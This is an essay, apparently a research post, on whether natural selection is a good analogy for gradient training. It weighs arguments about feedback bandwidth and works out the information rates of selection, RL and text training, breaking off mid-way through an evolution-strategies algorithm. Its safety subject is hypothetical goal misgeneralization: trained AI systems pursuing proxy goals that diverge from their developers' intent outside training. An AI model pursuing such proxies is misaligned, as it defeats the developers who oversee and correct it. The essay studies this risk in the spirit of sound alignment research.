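# Varying the feedback bandwidth of the outer loop in experiments on the evolution analogy

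## The evolution analogy and the objection about feedback

Natural selection makes heritable traits more or less common in a population because their carriers leave different numbers of descendants. It favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of an organism's genes reach later generations, counting its own offspring and those of relatives it helps. Selection acts on genomes, without foresight. A mutation alters a gene, which slightly changes how bodies and brains develop, and the mutation spreads if its carriers have more surviving offspring.

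Animals with brains also learn. A rat finds out where the food is, and a child picks up a language, as connections between neurons change. The genome specifies the layout of the brain, the rules by which connections change, and the reward circuits that make sugar pleasant and burns painful. It does not contain most of what the animal ends up knowing, and the animal's learned connections are lost when it dies. Learning is therefore an inner loop that runs inside a slower outer loop. The outer loop changes what each new learner starts with, as selection does by acting on genomes. The inner loop is the learning within one lifetime or one training run.

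Engineers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent. A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and a loss function L scores how bad the network's outputs are. For each weight *w* there is a derivative, ∂L/∂*w*, which gives the change in the loss if that weight alone moved slightly. A training step moves every weight a little way against its own derivative:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂L/∂*w*

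where η is a small number that sets the step size. Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes all these derivatives in a single backward pass through the network, for a few times the cost of running it forwards. A network with a billion weights therefore receives a billion separate corrections at each step.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parameters or actions caused a good or bad result. Backpropagation largely solves it for the weights. In reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and receives rewards, the harder part is tracing a late reward back to the action that caused it. Selection provides much less information. An organism's scalar fitness is a single number, the number of offspring it leaves, which reflects the combined effect of its good and bad genes. Good genes separate from bad ones only over many generations, as reproduction shuffles them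 into new combinations.

### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, colleagues who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe unless something changes, drew a warning from this two-level picture in 2022 essays. Steven Byrnes, who researches neuroscience and AI safety, quotes both at length in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025).

Soares starts with apes, which selection optimized for genetic fitness. Yet they ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and they could not have worked out how either act led to copies of their genes. Their human descendants can work this out, but they did not start eating and mating for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms.

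In this analogy, hunger and sexual pleasure are proxy goals, which an agent pursues because they correlated with the selected outcome during training. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect such goals from outer loops in general. When an agent holds a false belief, its predictions fail, and the optimizer can use those failures to correct the belief. A goal isn't corrected in this way as long as it produces the right behaviour on the cases that come up in training. Many different goals do so, and they produce different behaviour only on other cases. Yudkowsky applies this argument to both natural selection and gradient descent.

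The argument is that selection for reproduction, a very narrow criterion, produced creatures that pursue other things, so training an AI system for some outcome may produce a system that pursues something else. Developers might not find out until the system met conditions in which its proxy and their intended outcome diverged. Yudkowsky and Soares still use the analogy in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is the primary argument of the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", according to the essay *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*.

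Soares combined the argument with a forecast, the "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly leap ahead and its apparent good behaviour fails to carry over. Much of the published dispute is about this sudden leap. The claim about goals does not depend on it, since a system could become capable quite gradually and still pursue a proxy.

### The objection

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), which won first prize in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, disputes both halves. It describes one generation of an animal species. The animals learn throughout their lives, together taking billions of learning steps, but what they learned is lost when they die. Differences in reproductive success then slightly shift the balance of traits in the species, and the next generation starts again from its genes.

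Pope quantifies the imbalance by supposing that a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so one person's brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time that selection makes one. Human culture then let some of that learning outlast the people who did it. Pope estimates that even if only a ten-thousandth of it was passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. On this view, that accounts for humanity's sudden rise, and AI training has no comparable store of discarded learning that could suddenly be put to use.

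The 1.2 billion is only a count of steps at an assumed rate. "All is lost" is an overstatement even for other animals, because they also pass on some learning by teaching and imitation. The ratio also doesn't measure how much information goes into the single genetic update, which depends on how many bits selection can pass on.

For goals, the important part of the objection is that the two outer loops change different things. Selection adjusts genomes that specify reward circuits and learning rules. It never edits what a person has learned, and Pope points out that it does not intervene when someone's learning starts to lower their fitness. Training edits the trained weights directly. Yudkowsky's stock example of a taste that was never selected for is ice cream. A reader's summary of Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) gives the reply that the ancestral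 environment contained no ice cream, so selection could not act against the taste, whereas developers can penalize a bad habit when they see an AI system acquire it.

Pope also denies that the human case shows a trained system going wrong in new conditions. Modern people each learned their habits from scratch, from rewards in the modern world, rather than carrying them over from the savannah. In machine learning terms, ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs of the same starting design on different data, so it is no surprise that they came out different. A simulation in which agents relearn in the test environment therefore tests something different from one in which their learning has stopped.

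In a forum comment on related work, Pope summarized the point as "whitebox optimization being better at controlling stuff than blackbox optimization". A black-box optimizer has access only to the system's inputs and the resulting score, while a white-box optimizer can also compute how each internal parameter contributed to that score. Pope added that this helps even when the people using the optimizer don't understand how the system works internally.

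Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), raises a slightly different objection, about the role the analogy gives to gradient descent. Byrnes grants that the parallel holds at first sight. When engineers train a program to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm edits an inner one that maps pixels to moves, much as selection edited the brain. But the full analogy also requires the outer algorithm to do the main design work, and Byrnes doubts that AGI will come about that way. Automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles, so people design them. Byrnes therefore prefers to map the genome to the code that engineers write.

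| In biology | In the evolution analogy | In Byrnes's "genome = code" analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers writing the training code |
| Genome | Trained weights | The training code |
| Learning within a lifetime | Whatever the trained model learns while it runs | Gradient descent |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the running model behaves | How the trained model behaves |

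Under the right-hand mapping, gradient descent is an inner loop, so comparing it with selection is a category mistake. How convincing this objection is depends on how much of a human being one thinks the genome determines. In a reply to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes described evolution as mostly designing a learning algorithm. Byrnes contrasted this view with that of a school, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, that thinks learning within a lifetime matters less. Byrnes placed Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to that school and traced some of the disagreement to this difference.

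None of this made Byrnes optimistic. In the 2021 essay, he says he has no idea which route to AGI would be safer. In the 2023 answer, he still draws a modest lesson from evolution, that a system trained on a reward need not have that reward as its goal, or even know what the reward is.

### The replies

Pope argues that to repeat evolution's result for evolution's reasons, a developer would have to deliberately build an inner optimizer whose own objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times the optimization power of the outer one, and let it run unsupervised. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) argues that most of these conditions are unnecessary. The inner optimizer need not be built deliberately, and it only has to be better than the outer one at the things that count, not billions of times stronger. Supervision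 may also exist and still fail. For example, reproductive fitness acts on human cultures all the time, yet many of them now have very few children.

This is fair as a list of other ways things could go wrong, but it does less damage to Pope's argument, because his conditions were for a repeat of one particular mechanism. Mowshowitz's objection to the claim about separate training runs is stronger. If what people pursue depends so heavily on the data and conditions of their own learning, AI developers have little reason to feel reassured, because they keep training new systems on new data with new methods.

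Mowshowitz also defends evolution as evidence with a counterfactual. If humans had turned out to strive consciously for genetic fitness, everyone would have taken some comfort from it, so the fact that they do not must count the other way. The logic is sound, but it leaves open how much the fact counts. Let G be the hypothesis that outer loops in general tend to produce agents whose goals differ from what the loop selects for, and let E be the observation that human goals differ from genetic fitness. The strength of the evidence is the ratio P(E | G) / P(E | not G). If these probabilities are 0.99 and 0.9, fitness-seeking humans would have been strong evidence against G, since they would be ten times as likely if G were false (0.1 against 0.01), but E favours G by only 1.1 to 1. Pope in effect holds that P(E | not G) is close to 1, because evolution's two-level structure would produce the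 mismatch by itself. The human case alone cannot determine that probability.

Another reply, from the forum discussions of Pope's work, is that AI training shares evolution's handicaps. Evolution was unintelligent and had no foresight, and it compensated by making tiny changes over an enormous number of rounds, which also roughly describes gradient descent. Each step uses the current batch of data and the local slope, and does not account for how the finished system will behave elsewhere. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* adds mathematical support, noting that under a few assumptions the expected change in a trait under selection follows the gradient of fitness, and that backpropagation calculates the same update far more efficiently. The reply establishes that neither process accounts for situations outside training. Within training, however, gradient descent is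 still better informed, because it calculates which small changes would improve performance instead of guessing at them through mutation.

People who make the argument can concede that difference and keep their conclusion. Yudkowsky has written at length about how slow, random and blind evolution is, and marvels in *The Wonder of Evolution* that it works at all. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimist accepts that selection and gradient descent differ but considers the differences irrelevant to the moral, which is that the training objective will bear no resemblance to the goals of the resulting system. The other speaker, Simplicia, replies that in practice people train networks for incredibly specific tasks and get networks that do them. Both could be right about the cases they have in mind, since Yudkowsky's argument also predicts success on the trained task and places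 the trouble in cases that training never covered. If so, fine control over every weight might help very little in those cases, where it is most needed. I can't settle this from the arguments alone, and neither side offers an experiment.

Jacob Cannell instead rejects the premise. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Cannell argues that human intelligence was a triumph by evolution's own measure because it enormously increased the number of humans, whereas a serious mismatch of goals should have led clever species to extinction. Cannell's claim is about results and Soares's is about motives, so they do not quite address the same question. Measuring how much reproduction people forgo for their proxies would bear on both.

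The essay on selective breeding proposes breeding as a closer comparison than wild evolution. Breeders choose the trait they want and can change course when they dislike the results, but they still work through genes, one generation at a time. If they reliably get the temperaments they select for, then the crudeness of working through genes is not enough by itself to produce unintended goals.

Byrnes's later work shifts the emphasis to supervision. In the version that *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* summarizes, an intelligent designer called Ev sets up humanity's starting conditions, then goes away for 100,000 years. The danger in that story comes mainly from Ev's absence, not from generations or genes.

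All of these arguments draw on a history in which the outer loop received little information, could affect behaviour only through the genome, and made no changes during a learner's lifetime. It is impossible to tell from this one case whether the narrow feedback or the indirect route matters more. A simulation can separate the two by varying only the feedback bandwidth, meaning how much usable information about performance reaches the heritable parameters at each outer-loop step. The agents, their world, their inner learning rule and the selected outcome stay the same. Experimenters can then place the agents in an environment where the selected outcome and its usual accompaniments no longer occur together, and see which of them the agents pursue.

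## How much information selection and gradient training pass on

The phrase "a few bits per generation" goes back to the abstract of a 1995 paper by Robert Worden, which gave it as the typical upper limit on how much information a species can gain (quoted in Worden 2022, *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a postscript to that paper). Other estimates run from a fraction of a bit to thousands. Much of the spread comes from people counting different things, so the objection to the evolution analogy depends on which count it uses.

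A bit is the information needed to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. Picking out one of eight therefore takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

### The case for a few bits

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that the genes would arise by chance. Suppose one animal in 1,000 carries a useful gene variant and selection spreads it to all of them. On Kimura's measure, the population has gained log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. For the variant to spread, animals without it must leave fewer descendants. This reproductive loss is the "substitutional load", and Kimura showed that information accumulates in proportion to it. At the load he thought typical, 0.199, the rate is 0.199 / ln 2, or about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that a total on the order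 of 10⁸ bits had accumulated in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

Worden used family size to derive a limit on how much information selection can add. His measure, "genetic information in the phenotype", is based on how narrowly a species' observable traits cluster. A species that goes from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue gains one bit, and so does one that halves the spread of its body weights. If each pair has *n* offspring on average, the long-run gain across all traits under selection is at most about log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation, which is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen.

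Worden expects real rates to be much lower. In one of his examples, a trait needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. It arrives in ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. One animal in 16 has the right variant for a given stage by chance, and at a 2% advantage that variant takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. Ten stages take about 1,300 generations, which gives 0.03 bits per generation. But this calculation assumes the stages happen one after another. If the ten variants could spread at the same time, the trait would take far fewer generations to evolve.

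### What sexual recombination adds

David MacKay's 1999 paper *Rate of information acquisition by a species subject to natural selection* models gene variants spreading at the same time. A genome in the model has G bits, each good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. It gains roughly 1 bit per generation when mutation is the only source of variety, and on the order of √G bits with sexual recombination, which shuffles the parents' genes.

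The square root arises because the number of good bits is a sum over the genome, and its standard deviation across random genomes is √G/2. The better half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the survivors average about 0.4√G more good bits than their generation as a whole. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, this gain is about 4,000 bits in one generation. Mating then shuffles the genomes, which restores most of the spread, so selection can raise the number of good bits again in the next generation.

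Good bits are not the same as information, however. A site that is right with probability *p* carries 1 − H(*p*) bits, where

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

is the entropy, or average surprise, of a yes-or-no outcome. At *p* = 0.5 the site is random and carries nothing. Ten sites that are each right 60% of the time carry 0.29 bits between them, not six.

By this stricter measure, MacKay's population gains information very slowly at first. The first round of selection moves each of the 10⁸ sites from 50% right to about 50.004%, which gives the whole genome less than half a bit. But the information grows with the square of the distance from 50%, so later rounds add much more. Under the model's assumptions, and with a population large enough to keep its variety, selection gets nearly every site right in about 2√G = 20,000 generations. That averages 5,000 bits per generation,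 so the fast rate holds over the long run.

Worden rejects the model mainly because it adds up the effects of genes. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every enzyme to work, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum, and one failed part can ruin the whole. Multiplying fitness effects is a weak objection by itself, because a product of positive factors ranks individuals in the same order as the sum of their logarithms, and survival in MacKay's model depends only on the ranking. The dependence of each part on the others is a stronger objection, because when a variant helps only alongside several others, recombination keeps breaking up the combinations that work.

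There is therefore no universal constant to use in a simulation. A neural network's weights interact strongly, but small enough changes to them have roughly additive effects on performance. Evolved networks could therefore behave more like MacKay's genomes or more like Worden's, depending on how large the mutations are.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, encountered the same problem in an experiment. The essay used the count in which keeping 2 of 16 offspring gives 3 bits, and estimated the rate for mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation for the entire gene pool. It then assumed that every harmful mutation takes one death to remove, so at a copying error rate of 10⁻⁸ per DNA base, selection could maintain at most 10⁸ meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes.

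Yudkowsky wrote a short program to check the argument. Each pair of parents had four children, and the fitter half of the population survived. With a mutation probability of 0.1, one bit of selection maintained about 20 bits of information, rather than the 10 he expected. Wei Dai, a commenter on the essay, rewrote the program in a faster language and found that the amount of information that selection could maintain grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate.

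The LessWrong Wiki summary of the exchange explains why. Even if every mutation must be removed by a death, one death can remove many mutations, because the animals that die tend to carry more of them than average. If each genome has M harmful mutations on average, the better and worse halves of the population differ by around √M. In a genome of length L with a mutation rate of *u* per site, each generation adds about *u*L mutations, and selection can remove something like √L. The two balance at L ≈ 1/*u*². For *u* = 10⁻⁸ that would be 10¹⁶ bases, millions of times the length of the human genome, so the argument no longer sets a useful limit. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation but kept the broader view that species gain about a bit per generation, because nobody sees them gaining thousands.

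### Which count the objection needs

Selection that keeps 2 of every 4 offspring halves their number, which is 1 bit. Worden and Yudkowsky used this count, which describes a single lineage. A second count covers the whole population. If 15 of 30 individuals survive, there are 155,117,520 possible sets of survivors, so specifying which 15 survive takes log₂ 155,117,520, or about 27 bits. For large populations, this second count approaches one bit per individual.

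Wei Dai used this count to argue against Yudkowsky, concluding that a sexual species could gain up to the smaller of √G and N bits per generation, where N is the population size. Yudkowsky answered that an observer could read that many bits from a carefully coded choice of survivors, but that not all of them would end up in a reshuffled gene pool. Both points are right, because the choice of survivors can carry 27 bits without the genomes keeping all of them.

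In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, Watkins takes the coded choice literally. Alice, a geneticist in prison, catches wild fruit flies and breeds them selectively for many generations to encode a message. She then releases them, and her colleague Bob catches one, sequences its genome and tries to read the message. Bob may take only one fly because, if he could collect many, Alice could hide a long message in the mix of flies within a single generation. Each fly would then carry almost none of the message, which would not help explain how complex organisms evolve.

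The most that Alice can reliably send depends on the mutation rate *u*. If the genome is short enough for selection to keep every site fixed, the limit is about 0.69/*u* bits. With sex, a very long genome and a large enough population, it rises to about 0.11/*u*². At *u* = 0.001, these limits are roughly 690 and 115,000 bits. In the long genome, selection biases each site only slightly away from random, and the message is spread over all the sites. For asexual flies with population size *N*, the limit is on the order of (log *N*)/*u*, so they would need a population exponentially large in 1/*u* to match the sexual flies.

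These figures give the total information a genome can hold after long breeding, not the gain per generation. They are also upper limits, as Watkins says in a later set of slides, *Precision of adaptation*. The model lets every child draw its genes from the whole parent population, and selection acts directly on the genome.

For the rate of gain, the most general result comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They ask how differently a population would have turned out under mutation and drift alone, drift being the random change in heritable parameters that selection does not correct. Their measure of information, D, is the KL divergence between the outcomes with selection and the outcomes without it, that is, how far selection has moved the probabilities. They prove that in one generation

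ΔD ≤ *k* · N · C

where *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection picks both parents. C is the cost of selection, averaged over the states the population might be in:

C = Σ *x* · *ŵ* · log₂ *ŵ*

Here *x* is the share of the population with a given genotype and *ŵ* is that genotype's fitness relative to the average. C cannot exceed V/ln 2, where V is the variance of relative fitness. The size of the population and how much fitness varies within it therefore set the ceiling.

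The formula also shows how the competing counts are related. If selection keeps the fitter half, *ŵ* is 2 for half the population and 0 for the rest, so C = ½ · 2 · log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If it keeps one in eight, C = 3 bits. The count per lineage is therefore C, and the upper limit for the population is N times C, or 2N times C with two selected parents.

How close a population gets to the ceiling depends on how strong selection is. Hledík and colleagues follow a single new variant that starts in one individual of N. Under weak selection, the population can gain up to N bits per unit of cost. At the other extreme, the carrier becomes the parent of the entire next generation. The cost of selection and the information gained are then both log₂ N, so each unit of cost yields one bit. Most of the selection has gone into making the variant spread quickly, which doesn't affect its final frequency. Kimura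 and Worden used models that left out chance, and Hledík and colleagues identify this as the reason their limits were so strict.

Weak selection is efficient, but it adds very little information per variant. In a population of 100, a new variant with no advantage has a 1% chance of eventually taking over. If selection doubles that to 2%, it adds less than 0.006 bits. The total becomes substantial only when selection acts on many variants at once. In one of Hledík and colleagues' simulations, 40 individuals each had 1,000 sites with slight effects on a single trait. Selection shifted each site by 0.088 bits, so the population held 88 bits in all, at a cost of only 0.0012 bits per generation. At that cost, the population can gain at most about 0.1 bits per generation, so a genome that holds a lot of information need not have acquired it quickly.

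The objection to the evolution analogy concerns feedback bandwidth, so the relevant count is the one for the whole population, minus any information the genomes fail to keep. The count per lineage is too low. The 27-bit count assumes that every difference in survival reflects a heritable difference, and D includes patterns of variation across the population that no single genome contains.

A rough estimate for humans shows the size of the correction. Worden puts the breeding population of early *Homo sapiens* at about 10,000. If heritable differences gave relative fitness a variance V of 0.1, then for weak selection C is about V/(2 ln 2), or 0.07, and the ceiling is 2 × 10,000 × 0.07, roughly 1,400 bits per generation. The true gain may have been a tiny fraction of this, but "a few bits" is not a proven limit on what selection can pass to a gene pool.

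### Bits per token and bits per episode

Large language models train mostly by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text. Training compares each prediction with the actual token, which supplies −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model had given that token.

Reinforcement learning often gives much less information. The model attempts a task, which may take thousands of tokens of reasoning, and a checker returns pass or fail. If the model passes with probability *p*, the verdict carries H(*p*) bits on average. The table compares the two signals for a question with a one-token answer.

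| Model's chance of being right | Bits from seeing the right answer | Bits from one pass/fail verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.01 |

A model that is bad at a task therefore learns least from pass/fail rewards, because a failure that was already likely carries little information. GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. With 16 answers and a 1% pass rate, all 16 fail about 85% of the time. When that happens, no answer is better than the others, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

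In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the site of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord quantified the gap. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so each token can provide at most that much information in the first stages of training on text. Once the model has learned how common each token is and how context narrows the choice, about 3 bits per token are left. As a check, Ord assumed that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which also gives about 3 bits per token.

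For reinforcement learning, Ord assumed at least 10,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt at a hard maths problem. One verdict per attempt then gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. An attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour or more might use a million tokens. Ord estimated that the move to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

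Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* used the same reasoning to predict the result of an experiment. LoRA reduces the compute and memory needed to train a large model by freezing each weight matrix and training only a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. The rank is the width of these matrices, and at rank 1 each is a single row or column. If a pass/fail reward gives about one bit per attempt, even a tiny correction should be able to store everything the model learns.

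The company trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the training supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 correction with about 3 million parameters reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion weights, but in supervised training on large datasets, low-rank corrections fell behind full training.

The prediction succeeded, but the result does not measure the number of bits. Each parameter can store more than one bit, so a correction with 3 million parameters would also have had room for several million bits. The result is consistent with either one or ten bits per attempt. It does show that what the model learned from these rewards could be expressed in a very small space of changes.

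The number of bits is also a poor measure of their usefulness. Reinforcement learning can take a language model from rarely solving a type of problem to usually solving it within a few hundred or a few thousand steps, even if it supplies a million times less information. This is probably because most of the information in ordinary text is irrelevant to the task. A next-token loss penalizes a model even for failing to predict an author's choice of adjective, whereas a pass/fail verdict depends only on whether the model succeeds. After training on text, a model may need only a few relevant bits to change which of its existing abilities it uses. Reinforcement learning from scratch, which has no such abilities to draw on, is notoriously slow.

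Ord made some of these allowances himself. His figures are upper limits, and a model may not learn everything a signal offers. Success at the task is almost always relevant, whereas some text is nearly worthless to learn. A graded score could also carry more than one bit, though he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. He suspected that with so little information to learn from, models would improve greatly on the tasks they train on but little on others.

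The critics' claim that gradient training passes on far more information than selection holds for training on text, but not for all reinforcement learning. A training step on a million tokens of text, at 3 bits each, offers up to 3 million bits, about 2,000 times the ceiling of 1,400 bits per generation worked out above for early humans. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning on top of a text-trained model, received far less per step. Thinking Machines counts 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, so one step supplied at most 512 bits, less than the ceiling for a generation of early humans. For training of this kind, critics of the evolution analogy have to base their case on what gradient descent does with each bit rather than on the number of bits.

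### Bits in the signal, parameters in reach, and information kept

Backpropagation computes the adjustment to every weight from the weights, the data and the loss, so the adjustments contain no information about performance beyond what the data and the loss supplied. Part of the confusion comes from assuming that gradient descent must receive a great deal of information because it adjusts every weight, but the number of parameters an update can target doesn't measure the number of bits in the signal.

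A simple policy-gradient update, the basic form of reinforcement learning for language models, has almost no signal and a very wide reach:

Δ*w* = η · (R − *b*) · ∂ log π / ∂*w*

R is the reward for the attempt, *b* is the average reward for comparable attempts, and π is the probability the model gave to the actions it took. The derivatives give the direction in which to change the weights to make those actions more likely. The reward is a single number shared by all the weights, and it sets only whether to move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far, so one bit of reward can change 8 billion weights.

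A scalar fitness can reach every parameter too. When an animal leaves more offspring, all its genes become more common, including the useless ones. Evolution strategies (ES) also uses a single score to change every parameter: it randomly perturbs the whole network, multiplies each perturbation by its score, and moves towards the ones that score better. These perturbations are random, whereas the policy gradient is computed from how each weight affected the model's actions. Two optimizers can therefore receive the same number of bits from the same reward and still differ greatly in credit assignment. Swapping one for the other in an experiment changes the quality of the update direction even when the signal stays fixed.

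Noise decides how much of the signal is left to use. A measured fitness is the sum of a part that comes from the heritable parameters and a part that does not, such as luck in finding food. If both parts follow bell curves and are independent, one fitness reading carries

I = ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

bits about the heritable part. With Gaussian noise, no other distribution of the signal with the same variance does better. When the noise variance is three times the signal variance, I = ½ log₂(4/3), or about 0.2 bits per reading. Thirty individuals, read once each, give about 6 bits. It does not matter that a computer may store each score as a 32-bit number, since most of those digits record luck.

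The 30 readings carry 6 bits only if they come from different genomes. Thirty readings of the same genome reduce the noise in its average score, but they all measure one heritable value and together carry only ½ log₂(1 + 30/3), or about 1.7 bits. An experimenter with a fixed number of evaluations has to choose between testing more individuals and testing each one more accurately. This choice also affects the direction of the update and the strength of drift, since both depend on population size and noise.

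By the same formula, noise reduces the 27 bits from the counting example. Without noise, the choice of which 15 of the 30 individuals survive depends entirely on heritable differences, so all 27 bits are about the genomes. With three parts noise to one part signal, naming the survivors still takes 27 bits, but the choice can't reveal more about the genomes than the readings do, which is about 6 bits. In practice it reveals about an eighth of a bit per individual, or under 4 bits for the whole population, because reducing each reading to survival or death discards the size of the differences. An experimenter can make this reduction by adding noise alone, without changing the number of individuals, survivors or heritable parameters.

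## What population size and fitness noise do to an evolutionary update

Fitness noise and small populations both reduce how much information selection can use in each generation, but they degrade the update to the heritable parameters in different ways. The equations that show the difference treat evolution as noisy gradient ascent on a fitness function, the counterpart of gradient descent on a loss.

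### When evolution follows a gradient

The smallest possible population is a single parent that splits into an exact copy and a mutant, one of which survives to become the next parent. In this example, the genome is a list of continuous numbers, and the mutation is tiny and equally likely to point in any direction. Fitness is nearly linear over such a short distance, so the mutant's advantage depends only on how far uphill the mutation went. Uphill mutants survive more often than downhill ones. They are as likely to move left as right, so sideways movement cancels on average, and the average step points straight up the gradient.

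Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a more exact version for neural networks. Their procedure adds a random number with standard deviation σ to every weight. It then keeps the change with probability min(1, e^(−βΔL)), where ΔL is the change in the loss and β sets how strictly the procedure rejects bad changes. As σ shrinks, each weight follows

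d*w*/d*t* = −(βσ²/2) · ∂L/∂*w* + random noise of variance σ²

The average over many independent runs is therefore gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, even without a population. But any single run contains all the noise, and so does a single evolutionary history. Two processes can follow the same gradient on average even if one of them spends nearly all its time moving at random.

In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic start from a population genetics model. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of data.) Their algorithm tries N random changes to a network, scores each one separately and keeps the best. They prove that the best change converges to the gradient step as N goes to infinity and the maximum size of a change shrinks to zero, if the loss is smooth and its slope is not zero. The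 biological model also assumes one copy of each gene, selection strong enough to outweigh chance, and mutations so rare that each one spreads or dies out before the next arrives.

An infinite N is a demanding condition, because by their formula fewer than one random direction in 10³⁰ falls within 30 degrees of the gradient in 100 dimensions. Yet in 800 steps of only 20 tries each, their algorithm trained a network of 9,854 weights to recognize handwritten digits with over 60% accuracy. That is a poor score for this task, but far above the 10% expected from guessing. They suggest that many different directions are good enough, since even SGD updates from different batches of four images were typically about 80 degrees apart. If so, evolution can make progress without closely approximating the gradient.

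Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, derives an update for a whole cloud of genomes. In each generation, the average genome moves by the covariance between genome and relative fitness. For a tight, bell-shaped cloud, this gives

mean′ = mean + *v* · ∇log F + drift

*v*′ = *v* + *m*² − *b*²

where F is fitness, *v* is the variance among the genomes and *m*² is the variance that mutation adds. The variance acts as a learning rate, so a population with twice the variance moves twice as far on the same slope. Because the cloud keeps spreading, the simulation periodically narrows its attention to a random part of it. This removes variance *b*² from the cloud and adds drift of the same variance to the mean.

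The derivation assumes asexual reproduction and log fitness that is close to quadratic across the cloud. N does not appear in it because the full population is infinite. That population evolves without randomness, and the drift comes from following only part of it. Experimenters therefore can't imitate a small population by increasing *b*², because that changes which part of the population they follow without changing the population's size.

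The rule also covers populations that learn, as Grimmer shows in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*. There, the genome sets a network's starting weights and its learning rule, and every generation learns from scratch. The example is a species of bird whose young must learn to recognize predators, with each mistake carrying a chance *e* of death. Log fitness is then

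log F = log(reproductive capacity) + (number of mistakes) · log(1 − *e*)

If *e* is 1%, a bird that makes 100 mistakes has a 37% chance of surviving childhood, and one that makes 50 has a 61% chance. The outer loop follows a gradient that depends on the whole course of learning, so it favors birds that learn quickly as well as those that end up skilled. MAML++, an existing method for training networks to learn quickly, uses the same sum over a training run as its objective. An inner loop therefore does not by itself stop the outer loop from following a gradient.

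### What breaks the equivalence

The fitness function can change between generations. In Grimmer's bird example, each generation can face new predators, and each step then follows a different slope, much as each SGD step does with a new batch.

These equations assume a fixed fitness function, so they may not hold when an individual's fitness depends on the rest of the population. When males are scarce, for example, parents who tend to produce sons have more grandchildren, but as that tendency spreads, males become common and the advantage disappears. Similarly, in simulations where agents compete for food, a foraging habit that helps while it is rare may stop helping once every agent has it. An experimenter who wants the equations to hold can score each agent alone or against opponents that never change.

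Other departures from the gradient result are less serious. Large mutations overshoot the region where the fitness slope is constant. If mutation favours some directions, the average step is biased towards them. When several useful mutations arise at once in an asexual population, their carriers compete and all but one lineage may be lost. Sexual recombination can combine the mutations, which restores the gradient result as long as they don't change one another's effects.

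When every assumption holds, evolution in these models is noisy gradient ascent, but its noise differs from that of SGD, which comes from the choice of data. If two weights rise together on every example, they also rise together in every batch. Symmetric random mutation varies them independently, so its noise has none of the structure that data would give it.

### One step of an evolution strategy

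Kucharavy and colleagues' analysis does not cover evolution strategies (ES), because ES combines many perturbations into one update instead of choosing between them. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) studies the version of ES now used on language models.

1. Take a parent network whose *d* parameters form a list θ.
2. Draw N random directions ε₁ to ε_N, each with an independent standard bell-curve number for every parameter.
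3. Build N perturbed copies θ + σεᵢ and measure the reward Rᵢ of each.
4. Convert each reward to a z-score, Zᵢ, by subtracting the population's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation.
5. Move the parent to θ + (α/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ and discard the copies.

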